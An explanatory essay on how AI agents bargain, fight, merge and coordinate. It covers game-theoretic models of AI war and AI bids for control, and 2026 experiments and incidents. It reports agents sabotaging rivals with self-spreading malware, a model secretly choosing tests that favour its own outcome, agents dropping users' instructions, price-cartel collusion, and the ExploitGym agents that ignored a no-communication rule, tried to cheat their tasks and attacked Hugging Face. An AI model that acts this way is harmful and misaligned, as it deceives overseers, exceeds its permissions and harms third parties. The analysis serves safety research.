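War can be attractive even when power is stable, if peace requires both sides to keep paying for defence. In Powell's model, at least one very patient state prefers to attack whenever war would destroy a smaller share of resources than the two sides together must spend on deterring each other forever. If each side spends 15% of the total on defence, for example, such a state can prefer a war that destroys 20% to a peace that uses up 30%. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the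 United States to war or to "some form of dictatorial government".

Powell's explanation of shifting power has gaps. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that it does not say how fighting solves the commitment problem. In the example above, the winner takes everything in both periods, so no promises are needed afterwards. A war that left the rising agent intact would solve much less of the problem. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that rising states in standard models keep the peace while they grow stronger. Yet Germany and Japan, which they describe as weak and rising, fought in the Second World War.

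### Agents that improve or rewrite themselves

Software agents could gain power much faster than states do. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the model to conflict between people and AI systems with roughly human-level power. He gives three reasons to expect large shifts in power: language models have improved predictably with more data and computing power, they sometimes seem to gain abilities suddenly, and AI systems may increasingly improve AI systems. People who expect such a shift might attack early, or the AIs might expect that attack and attack first.

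The same reasoning can apply between AIs, but only if they improve at different rates. If two rivals double their abilities together, neither may gain an advantage. A sudden jump in test scores also does not necessarily mean a sudden jump in power. Goldstein acknowledges that there is no obvious way to convert a multiple-choice test score into a chance of winning a war.

Some agreements that would prevent such a war would themselves shift power. Goldstein discusses an AI's right to improve itself and people's ability to switch it off. An AI that is allowed to improve a little becomes a little stronger, and one that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker. He concludes that there is no obvious compromise on self-improvement. By Powell's condition, this is too pessimistic, because a small enough shift does not prevent a deal. The two sides could agree on a series of limited improvements if each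 can check that the other has kept to the limits. Goldstein does recommend capping the growth of AI capabilities and measuring them better.

Self-modification might also let agents make the commitments that states cannot. In the example above, the rising agent could change its goals so that it will want the declining agent to have 0.3 of the second unit. If the declining agent believes the change is real and permanent, it expects 1.3 from peace and has no reason to attack. The rising agent then expects 0.7 instead of 0.4, so it has a strong reason to make the change.

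An AI designed to keep its bargains can still be an expected utility maximiser, although Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say in a draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*, that it would not be. An agent that keeps a promise because it made one gives weight to the past, so it is not a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense. But an agent that has come to want its rival to have 0.3 units can hand them over purely for the result. It also has no reason to reverse this change in its goals later. An agent that kept its old goals and gained a rule against breaking promises would have reason to look for a way round the rule.

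The declining agent still has to check that the program it sees is the one that will run, and that the rising agent will not build a successor with the old goals. Even if the rising agent changes its goals honestly, the change might not last, because the agent is about to become more powerful, perhaps by rewriting much of itself, and neither side can fully examine that process in advance.

However, the commitment does not have to be perfectly reliable. Let *s* be the probability that the new goals survive. If they do not, the declining agent gets only 0.1 in the second period. Its expected total from waiting is

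1 + 0.3*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*) = 1.1 + 0.2*s*,

which is more than 1.2 if *s* is above 50%. If the rising agent adopts the goal of handing over 0.5 instead of 0.3, *s* has to exceed only 25%. A larger concession can therefore make up for some doubt, but the declining agent then has a reason to exaggerate its doubts, and the two still have to agree on the amount.

The rising agent could instead limit its own growth, so that it could secure no more than 0.75 in the second period. It could keep its goals, but it might give up useful abilities, and the declining agent would still need to check that the limit worked. A merger would be a more drastic way to bind a future self. Self-modification gives agents options that states do not have, but it helps only if they can prove what they have done before the other side decides whether to attack.

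### Bids for control

An agent may try to end this instability by defeating all its rivals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask when the first sufficiently powerful AI would succeed. They assume that each AI seeks power, and that an attack permanently disables any rival that has not completed its defence. In their simplest model, the leader wins if

attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the second AI is behind the first. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare, the rival is 20 days behind and its defence takes 15 days. The leader can win with five days to spare. If it waits a week before starting, its rival will be ready.

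Whether the leader attacks also depends on what it expects from success, failure and peace. Suppose it values control at 10, peaceful coexistence at 6 and a failed attack at 2. An attack is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 50%. If a failed attack were no worse than coexistence, any chance of success would be enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend making failed attacks worse for the attacker.

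They also argue that having more rivals discourages attacks. The leader has to divide its resources and defeat every rival to gain control. If it has a 90% chance against each, independently of the others, it has a 53% chance of defeating six but only a 48% chance of defeating seven. With the values above, the seventh rival is enough to deter it. More rivals also mean more possible attackers, so each AI has a stronger reason to spend its time on defence. An AI that is unsure whether it is the leader should be even more cautious, because a rival may already be preparing to attack it.

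The deterrent is much weaker if the rivals share the same flaws. If they all run the same software, an attack that works against one may work against all, and the leader's chance of success could stay near 90% no matter how many rivals there are.

More rivals can also make an attack more likely by making peace less attractive. If the leader fears that a rival will eventually overtake and attack it, it might value coexistence at 3 instead of 6. It would then attack if its chance of success were above 12.5%. With 19 independent rivals, its chance would still be 13.5%, so deterring it would take 20.

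The leader may also expect its advantage to shrink. With steady growth, an AI that is six months ahead is twice as capable as its rival after its first year, but only 11% more capable after five years. If the ratio of their capabilities decides the outcome, the leader's chance of winning falls over time and, like Powell's declining agent, it has reason to attack early. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that the leader's chance stays the same or increases if capabilities grow at least steadily. For steady growth, this holds if the outcome depends on the difference between capabilities instead.

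Unpredictable rivals are a particular problem for slow plans. If a bid for control takes 20 steps and each has an independent 95% chance of working, the plan has about a 36% chance of succeeding. A plan with three such steps has about an 86% chance. An agent can improve its odds by re-planning after a setback and by gathering money and computing power, which will be useful whatever its rivals do. But re-planning takes time, during which the rivals may discover the bid or finish their defences. Unpredictable rivals may therefore deter slow plans while making a quick attack more tempting.

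Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the contest as a single encounter. They leave out bargaining, arguing that the second AI would gain nothing from making concessions because the leader would still benefit from attacking afterwards. But they accept that large gains from trade might give the leader a reason to keep an agreement, which would make it more likely that several AIs survive.

This assumption also affects Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's advice about information. They recommend making AIs less certain of one another's capabilities, so that none can be confident of winning. Goldstein's paper on war instead recommends measuring AI capabilities more accurately, because two sides that disagree about who would win may find no deal that both accept. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge the tension in a footnote, explaining that information helps prevent conflict only if the parties can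 strike a bargain and keep it.

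## Coalitions and mergers

With three agents, any two can reach an agreement at the third's expense. *split a dollar game* presents a simple model of this. Three players begin with a third of a dollar each, and any two can vote to replace the current division with one they both prefer.

### Majority cycles

The table shows one way the votes could go if the prize is worth 1.

| Vote | A | B | C | Who votes for the change |
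|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | A and B |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | B and C |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A and C |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | A and B |

After each vote, the agent left with nothing can always offer one of the winners slightly more than that winner has now, so the votes can continue forever.

The core is the set of outcomes that no coalition can improve on for all its members by acting alone. Here the core is empty. Any two agents can take the whole prize of 1, so a division is in the core only if every pair holds at least 1 between them. The three pairs' holdings would then have to add up to at least 3. But each agent belongs to two pairs, so the sum counts the prize twice and comes to only 2.

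Whether the core is empty depends on how much two agents can get without the third. If a pair could secure only *x* of the prize, then by the same sum, the core is empty when 3*x* > 2, or *x* > 2/3. Suppose A and B would lose 40% of the prize in a fight to exclude C. They would have 0.6 between them, less than the 2/3 they hold under an equal split, so the equal split is stable.

Agents that look ahead may also stop the cycle. When C offers B 0.6, B can foresee that A will then offer C 0.5, which would leave B with nothing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 solution consists of the three divisions in which two agents get half each. No majority would switch from one of these to another, because only one agent would gain. Under any other division, at least two agents have less than half, and those two would rather split the prize equally. But the solution does not determine which two agents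 share the prize. Each agent wants to be in the winning pair, so each has a reason to close a deal before it knows much about its partner, as in a commitment race. Learning from experience may not determine the pair either, since Sanders and colleagues found that adding players makes it harder for learning agents to reach a stable pattern.

### When everyone must agree

A group can prevent majority cycles by requiring unanimity, but this gives every member a veto. Suppose an agent wants to build a data centre worth 100 on ten sites that belong to ten other agents. Each site is worth 5 to its owner, so the project would create a gain of 50. If nine owners agree to sell for 5 each, the tenth can demand up to 55. Every owner therefore wants to be the last to agree, and if they all wait, nobody sells.

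Private information makes unanimity even harder. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) study a yes-or-no decision that requires everyone's agreement. Each agent privately knows what a "yes" is worth to it, and the agents' values are independent. Under very mild further conditions, the probability that the group approves a worthwhile project falls towards zero as the group grows, even in some cases where everyone knows that the project is worthwhile.

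For example, suppose a shared facility costs 4 per agent, and each agent values it at either 2 or 10 with equal probability. The average value is 6, so a large group would almost always gain by building it. Agents that value it at 2 will not pay more than 2, so the others have to make up the difference. But an agent that values it at 10 can claim to value it at 2. It will pay more only if an honest report makes the group more likely to build the facility.

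Let *H* be the probability that the group builds if a given agent reports 10, and *L* the probability if it reports 2. An agent that values the facility at 2 pays at most 2*L* on average. An agent that values it at 10 could gain at least 8*L* by reporting 2, so it pays at most 10*H* − 8*L*. The average payment covers the average cost only if

½(2*L*) + ½(10*H* − 8*L*) ≥ 4 × ½(*H* + *L*),

which means that *H* must be at least 5/3 of *L*. Each agent's report therefore has to make a large difference to the outcome, and in a large group it cannot. With ten agents, building is worthwhile about 95% of the time, but even the best voluntary rules achieve it only about 49% of the time. With 100 agents, building is practically always worthwhile, but the best rules achieve it less than 2% of the time.

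Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, describe the same temptation for changes that help some agents and hurt others. Those who gain understate their gains to avoid paying, and those who lose exaggerate their losses to get more compensation. The only reason to be honest is that a lie might stop a change the agent wants, and this reason weakens as the group grows. Their example is American oil fields, which several companies often share and could exploit more efficiently as a single operation. In 1975, more than a century after the discovery of oil in the United States, as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas were still not fully under joint operation, although the companies generally agreed that joint operation was efficient. The example fits the theory, but another explanation could be that some companies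 rejected a good deal in the hope of a better one, which Lehrer and Neeman's model leaves out.

The result can change if the agents' values are correlated. *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer, 1998) considers a group deciding whether to let a polluting plant operate. Scientific news affects everyone's estimate of the harm, so an agent that expects little harm will think that others probably do too. The group can compensate agents that report severe harm only if everyone reports it. In a large group, an agent that expects little harm thinks such agreement is very unlikely, so it has almost nothing to gain by exaggerating. Large groups can then reach the efficient decision, as long as someone can absorb large swings in the total compensation.

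Lehrer and Neeman doubt that values are usually correlated in this way. They expect agents to know more than others about their neighbours, but to hold similar beliefs about the whole group, because facts about it are public. If so, voluntary bargaining fails in large groups under any rule that depends only on how many agents gave each answer, not on who gave it. Rules that used the agents' identities might do better, but they would have to track how each agent relates to every other. Lehrer and Neeman think this would take too many resources in large groups, though that might matter less for software agents.

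It also matters whether the project's cost grows with the number of participants. In *Public-Good Provision with Many Participants* (Hellwig, 2003), it does not, and provision approaches the efficient level as the group grows, provided that this level is bounded. If the facility in the example cost 200 regardless of how many agents used it, 100 agents could each pay 2 and nobody would object.

Removing the veto is another solution. Hellwig and Bierbrauer (2009) show that a large economy can then make efficient decisions by sharing costs equally. In the example, every agent would pay 4, so about half would gain 6 and the rest would lose 2. But someone has to make the losers pay, and a multipolar environment may have no agent that can. Letting agents opt out does not help if they can still use what the others build. Konishi and Shinohara (2010) find that, under many cost-sharing rules, provision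 then falls towards zero as the economy grows.

### The case that advanced agents will coordinate easily

Many of these failures occur because agents cannot prove what they want or bind themselves to a deal, but some writers expect advanced AI agents to be able to do both.

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares two ways for companies to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each has private information. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but have to keep making sure that the people running the new company serve its owners. Two AIs could avoid this ongoing oversight by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utilities, then giving it all their information and assets. They would only have to check the new AI while building it, which Dai thinks is much easier than verifying what code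 an existing AI is running. He concludes that any society of AIs may merge voluntarily into one.

An existing AI could use a similar method, which Dai credits to Tim Freeman, to prove what code it runs. It would agree to be replaced by a new AI running that code, and the other side would help monitor its construction. The old AI would then hand over its resources to the new AI and shut down. The two sides could also transfer resources to a joint successor gradually, so neither could gain much by cheating at any one step.

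Dai develops the argument in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. Robin Hanson had suggested that people could live securely among far more capable robots if the same laws kept peace among the robots and between robots and people. Dai replies that AIs able to merge would not need such laws. In discussing the post, he also argued that people fail to cooperate mainly because they cannot enforce agreements. For example, employees of a large company might all benefit if everyone stopped shirking and playing office politics, but nobody can enforce an agreement to stop. If Dai is right, AIs could cooperate much better than people without being any better at bargaining.

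In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that superintelligences will be able to coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, even if their knowledge of it is only probabilistic. He expects twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with each other but not with humanity, because people could not reason reliably about such code. He, Barasz and colleagues designed a simple version of this idea in programs that cooperate when they can prove that their opponent will.

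Thane Ruthenis thinks AIs could ally against people without proofs or mergers. He is responding to the idea that people could control several misaligned AIs by playing them off against one another. He expects the AIs to cooperate because they will be able to negotiate with each other much faster and more precisely than with people. He imagines two colonial powers that hate each other, and a local tribe that offers to help one of them trap the other. The powers meet each other far more often than either meets the tribe. Over those meetings, the rival learns of the plan and makes a better offer, and the two powers join forces against the tribe.

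Ruthenis's argument suggests that in a game like the one above, the two agents that communicate best will form a pair. However, the Aztecs and the Tlaxcalans both spoke Nahuatl, and in 1519 the Tlaxcalans allied with the Spanish against the Aztecs. An agent that communicates less well can also offer better terms. If two AIs plan to split a prize equally, people could offer one of them 60%. That AI has a reason to accept if it believes that people will keep their word and that the other AI will not offer more. Ruthenis's case is therefore strongest where people cannot make credible promises to an AI or check the promises it makes to them.

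### How a merger works

In 1955, Harsanyi proved a theorem that explains why Dai's successor would maximise a weighted average. Suppose that a group and all its members maximise expected utility using the same beliefs, and that the group prefers any change that all its members prefer. The group's utility must then be equivalent to a weighted sum of theirs. For two agents, this can be written as

*U* = *w* × *U*_A + (1 − *w*) × *U*_B,

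where *w* is the weight on A's utility.

Suppose the successor has 100 units of computing to divide between A's project and B's project, and the value of each project is the square root of the units it receives. The successor gives A and B units in the ratio *w*² to (1 − *w*)². With equal weights, each project gets 50 units. If A's weight *w* is 0.6, A's project gets about 69.

Weights work less well if value is proportional to the number of units. The successor then gives everything to A if *w* is above 0.5 and everything to B if *w* is below 0.5. If *w* is exactly 0.5, it is indifferent to how the units are divided. The agents could agree on a lottery, but the loser would have a strong reason to back out unless the successor already controlled everything.

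Equal weights can still benefit both agents if their needs vary. Suppose one agent will turn out to value each unit at 2 and the other at 1, and each is equally likely to be the one with the higher value. An even split of the 100 units is worth 75 to each agent on average. A successor with equal weights gives all 100 units to the agent that values them more, which is worth 100 to each on average.

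Agents may also have different beliefs. Dai suggested in 2008 that the successor could use a weighted average of these too. In 2017, Critch showed that agents can generally do better, by their own estimates, if the successor judges each agent's interests using that agent's own beliefs. It then maximises

*w* × E_A[*U*_A] + (1 − *w*) × E_B[*U*_B],

where E_A and E_B are expected values according to A and B. When the successor observes some event *e*, the ratio of A's weight to B's changes from *w* : (1 − *w*) to

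*w* × P_A(*e*) : (1 − *w*) × P_B(*e*),

where P_A(*e*) and P_B(*e*) are the probabilities that A and B gave to that event. Weight therefore shifts towards the agent that predicts better. If the weights start equal and A gave the event a probability of 80% while B gave it 40%, A's weight rises to two-thirds. After ten such observations, B's weight is only about 0.1%.

Both agents can accept this in advance because each expects to be right. Suppose A is 90% sure that an experiment will succeed, B is 90% sure that it will fail, and each values computing in proportion to how much it gets. A successor that starts with equal weights gives all 100 units of computing to whichever agent was right. Each agent therefore expects 90 units, compared with 50 from an even split. Only one can be right, and the other will get nothing. The successor must be built so that the losing agent, or anyone still loyal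 to its goals, cannot undo the deal.

### Agreeing on the weights

Choosing the weights amounts to choosing how to divide the gains. In the square-root example, raising *w* from 0.5 to 0.6 moves about 19 units from B to A, so the agents face the same bargaining problem they would face without a merger. They can prefer different weights for the same reasons they can prefer different bargaining solutions.

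They also need to agree on how to compare their utilities, because each agent's scale is arbitrary. If A convinces B that computing matters 50% more to it than it really does, a merger with nominally equal weights gives A 69 units instead of 50. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in an exchange with Dai that joint construction might not prevent this. A could claim that a small share would make it very angry, then use the construction process to become an agent for which this was true. B would have proof of A's new goals, but A would have adopted them only to get a better deal.

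Dai replied that the agents could base the merger on their original goals, which a superintelligence could probably guess well from records of how each agent was trained. Ngo is less confident, because an agent that is better at detecting deception may face a rival equally good at deceiving. An AI's behaviour when it was less capable might not show what it wants, since a later change in behaviour could be sincere or could reflect a greater ability to hide its goals.

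Adding more agents brings back the problems of coalitions and holdouts. If A, B and C must all approve a merger, each can refuse to sign until it gets a larger weight. If two can merge without the third, they may do better by excluding it. In the majority game, a merged pair would keep the whole prize and end the cycle. But until the merger is final, C can offer A or B a better deal, so the cycle may move to the negotiations over who merges with whom. Dai's prediction that all AIs will merge into one is therefore more plausible when excluding an agent leaves the others with much less to share. With three equal agents, this means no pair can secure more than two-thirds of what all three could get together.

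### Building a successor that both sides trust

Joint construction lets both agents see the successor's code, but they also need to know what that code will do. Ngo notes that knowing this is feasible if the code contains an explicit utility function. If the successor is a neural network that nobody can interpret, the agents could watch every step of its construction and still not know its goals.

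Even a small chance of sabotage can make a merger unattractive. Suppose trading gives each agent a payoff of 50 and an honest merger gives each 60, but an agent gets nothing if its partner has secretly tampered with the successor. The agent should merge only if it is more than 83% sure that its partner is honest, because it risks losing 50 to gain an extra 10. If the agents cannot trade and would get only 10 each without a merger, the threshold falls to 17%.

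Agents that cannot merge may still be able to rewrite themselves to share one combined goal. Dai suggests that a trusted third party could check that everyone had done so. But he points out that this process could stop when only two groups are left, because nobody would remain to act as the third party.

Ngo thinks agents will often refuse to give all their power to one successor. He compares a merger to a marriage in which one spouse becomes dictator and promises to consider the other's interests. Once in power, the dictator has no incentive to keep the promise. Ngo expects agents to keep some power for themselves even if this is inefficient, as countries accept some of the inefficiency of democracy. He suggests they could instead agree on a way to make decisions that gives each agent some control, such as voting, auctions or letting one agent cut a cake and the other choose a piece.

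These methods can waste value. Suppose a cake is half chocolate and half vanilla, A wants only the chocolate and B wants only the vanilla. If A cuts the cake without knowing what B likes, its safest choice is to put half of each flavour in each piece. Each agent then gets half of what it wants, whereas a successor that knew their tastes could give A all the chocolate and B all the vanilla. Defenders of mergers argue that rational agents would not settle for an arrangement when another would leave both better off. This is a good reason to merge if the agents can build a successor they both trust. If they cannot, each risks losing everything by merging, and keeping some power may be better.

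The ability to merge could also put pressure on agents that do not want to merge. Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* considers an AI that lets people shut it down or change how it works. This AI probably could not merge with one that lacked this property, which could put it at a disadvantage. Developers would then have a reason to remove a safety feature to stay competitive.

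Agents with simple, clear goals may find it easiest to merge. Ngo gives the example of companies, which can combine fairly easily because they mostly aim to make money for shareholders. Similarly, a royal marriage helped unite Spain because the agreement had to satisfy two rulers rather than everyone they ruled. Dai worries that people, or AIs acting for them, will rush to simplify their goals to join a powerful coalition before they understand what they really value. Ngo is more optimistic because few existing agents would want their goals greatly simplified, so they share an interest in limiting this kind of competition. But this would require an agreement among many parties, and any party that broke it could gain an advantage by merging first.

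## How AI agents behave when they share an environment

By 2026, AI agents could work for hours or days without supervision, so researchers could watch what happened when many of them shared files, markets and tools. Some agents fought over a task when a short conversation could have settled the dispute. In another case, hundreds of agents organised themselves to work on a project that nobody had asked for.

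### Three agents and one codebase

The most direct test of conflict comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). The researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model access to a Python program and told each to rewrite it in another language. Each copy had a different target language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers let them work for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model.

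The program could end up in only one language, so at most one copy could carry out its instructions. Copies of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and sabotaged the others', sometimes with self-spreading malware.

An episode ended by force if one copy locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all agreed on a way to stop. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of episodes, or about 118 of 120. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

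The truce rate includes some episodes that involved fighting. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one copy won by force, then let the others back in and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not uniformly more cooperative, because they can also take forceful action sooner. But a copy that cared only about its assigned language would have had little reason to give up control after winning.

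Truces often began when the copies realised that the others had conflicting instructions, not hostile motives. They left notes of apology among the files, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide. Agents in a truly multipolar environment would have no one to ask, so they could not rely on this solution.

In several episodes, copies of Mythos 5 settled the matter themselves by holding a tournament to see which language gave the fastest program. The copy assigned to Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen doing so. The other two accepted the tests, lost and handed over the codebase. Unlike the agents in the data centre example, they accepted a standard that a rival had chosen. They also abandoned their users' instructions without asking the users.

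### When copies make the same choice

Copies of the same model often acted alike in Anthropic's experiments, even when they had many options. In one, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branches of a software project the same name. When the researchers asked a group to build something impressive, over half the agents chose one of two kinds of program, although they could have discussed their plans.

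The agents' similarity did not help them cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They could communicate, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their rewards. Evidential reasoning can help only if agents act alike and notice that they do. Experiments in which models were told they were playing against themselves had mixed results. Anthropic does not report the payoffs or the number of rounds, so it is hard to tell whether the agents were trying to defect just before the others or shared a habit.

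Shared habits can also exhaust a shared resource. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. An agent that sends more requests than the rest may get served first, but if they all send more, none gains an advantage and the system becomes overloaded. Anthropic suggests that a forum where agents could agree on rules might prevent this, depending on the model and its instructions.

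In a pricing game, acting alike was profitable. Between three and eight agents sold the same product, which cost each of them 10 to buy, and each had the goal of maximising its own profit. If they met only once, each would have reason to undercut the others until the price was close to 10. Repeated play changes this. Suppose *n* sellers divide a fixed profit equally in each round, and value each round at a fraction γ of the one before. A seller that undercuts the others takes the whole profit once, then earns nothing because the rest cut their prices too. Keeping the price high is at least as good if

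1/(*n*(1 − γ)) ≥ 1, or γ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Three sellers can therefore sustain a high price if γ is at least 2/3, and eight can if it is at least 7/8. When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched prices to the penny by reading a public list. Patient consequentialists could behave this way, but so could agents that copied the going price.

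### Sharing work and knowledge

Agents with the same goal can have trouble working together, especially when they depend on one another's work. Anthropic first tested a task that is easy to divide, giving 45 agents a shared forum and asking them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. Agents running Mythos Preview found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens, the small pieces of text that language models produce. Agents that worked separately on assigned parts of the code found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens. The coordinated group found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of its flaws were in places where the separate agents had not been looking. In the places that both groups searched, their rates were similar. Only 12 flaws were found by both groups, so coordination seems to have helped mainly by letting agents choose where to look and specialise.

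The second task was to build a browser-based fantasy game. Groups of 10 to 80 agents worked for 12 hours, each on its own machine, with a shared forum and code repository. To add work to the game, an agent had to propose a change and get it merged into the shared code. As the groups grew, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents merged a much smaller share of their proposals. In groups of 80, they opened 876 and 980 proposals respectively but merged few, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their proposals, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and still merged most of their proposals.

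The researchers also tried assigning roles to teams and putting one agent in charge of the rest. Neither made much difference, and all the games were bad. The experiment shows that newer models get in one another's way less, but not that they can turn the work of 80 agents into a good product.

Groups also often failed to pool what their members knew. In a third experiment, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents showed which was right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups running other models did so only 17–36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The agents in each group had no conflict of interest, but each had to realise that its own information mattered,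 and the others had to let it outweigh what they already agreed on.

More trust would help with that problem but make agents easier to deceive. In an Anthropic test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scripted sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85% by working out which reports contradicted the others. People handle this trade-off partly through reputations, courts and peer review, which Anthropic notes agents do not yet have.

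Anthropic concludes that coordination does not naturally emerge from greater intelligence or from aligning each agent individually. Its own results show that intelligence is not enough by itself, but they also suggest that it helps, since Mythos 5 did best at reaching truces, pooling facts and detecting lies.

### Bargaining, public goods and competing businesses

Language models often reach agreement too easily in bargaining experiments. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) attributes this to initial training that rewards fluent, agreeable text rather than strategic skill. It also points out that when models negotiate in ordinary conversation, it can be unclear whether a price is a binding offer, a hypothetical or a reference to the market. This ambiguity can prevent an agent from committing itself to a price, because the other side has to know that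 it is making a commitment.

Social dilemmas give agents a stronger temptation to act selfishly. In the public-goods game of *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), ten agents start with 10 tokens each and choose what share of their wealth to contribute in each of ten rounds. The game triples the contributions and divides them equally, so an agent gets back only 0.3 of each token it gives. Everyone finishes with 10 tokens if nobody contributes, but with 590,490 if everyone contributes everything, because each agent's wealth then triples every round. Better reasoning does not necessarily lead to more contributions. *Corrupted by Reasoning*, cited in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), found that models trained to reason became free-riders in public-goods games. A selfish causal reasoner would also free-ride in the last round of a game like this one.

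Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a longer competition called Vending-Bench Arena, in which several models operate rival vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. They can email one another, trade and send money. In a July 2026 round, the agents knew that their rivals were AIs but not which models they were, according to TechFeed. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the three began to coordinate prices once they learned that they would compete on a busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price, then soon sold below it. A single round cannot show that GPT-5.6 Sol finished first because it broke the agreement, but it does show that an agent may break an agreement that nobody can enforce.

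Models differ in how readily they collude. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs. It also planned to become a competitor's supplier and then use the competitor's dependence to dictate its prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no deception by Opus 4.8, which formed cartels less often than earlier Claude models but also earned less.

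The instructions probably account for some of this behaviour. *Andon Labs* quotes the prompt for an Arena test of Mythos Preview, which told the agents that they were competing and threatened the less profitable ones with shutdown. The agents may have fixed prices to avoid being shut down. Equally capable agents with a milder prompt might have behaved differently.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI gave a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym to tens of thousands of agents that were not supposed to communicate with one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages anyway, and about 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs these events for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that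 study the risks of AI. About 95% of the agents involved ran the same internal OpenAI model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

Each agent had to break into a program using one specified flaw, but an estimated 30–40% of these tasks were impossible. Many of the agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one of them left a message asking others for ideas, which started a shared message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the board. By the end of 13 July, agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

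The agents quickly divided the work among themselves. The agent that had started the board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. This second agent divided the search for a way to cheat into projects and assigned them to other agents, which often delegated parts of them. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to it. Nobody had appointed it as coordinator, and the agents had not merged or proved anything about one another's code.

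The agents also invented rules for sharing equipment. They named an owner for each shared item, and other agents could call for a hold or veto a plan. In one case, the owner of an important file stopped responding and the file disappeared. Another agent had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace it. It looked at what others had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it.

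These rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead when nobody replied. Others ignored holds or overwrote one another's work. At first, any agent could post under any name, and on 13 July one accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began signing messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day. But at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

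On 11 July, an agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds of others left their projects to join the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period soon took part. They mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring worked, although many had no clear idea how the attack would help. They had worked out the right answers to their tasks within hours of starting the board, but believed that the scorer would read their records and reject answers they had not obtained by the intended method. The scorer would not have done this, and according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting those answers.

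Hundreds of agents worked for days to overcome an obstacle that did not exist. They had read the same paper about the test, and nearly all ran the same model, so they were likely to share the mistake instead of correcting it. The agents were good at dividing up work and spreading discoveries, but much worse at questioning the assumption behind the project.

Wijk and colleagues warn that their picture of the incident may be distorted. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse the transcripts. It made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so it may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were. The agents on the board were also a small and unusual part of the tens of thousands that took the test, since most of those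 on the board had found it while looking for ways to cheat.

A second case suggests that unrequested coordination is not limited to OpenAI's models. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) cites tests of Mythos 5 by the UK's AI Security Institute. Copies of the model in separate tests coordinated through public code repositories and used online accounts that other agents had created. Anderson, who works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, considers this less serious than the Hugging Face incident.

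### Why the agents helped one another

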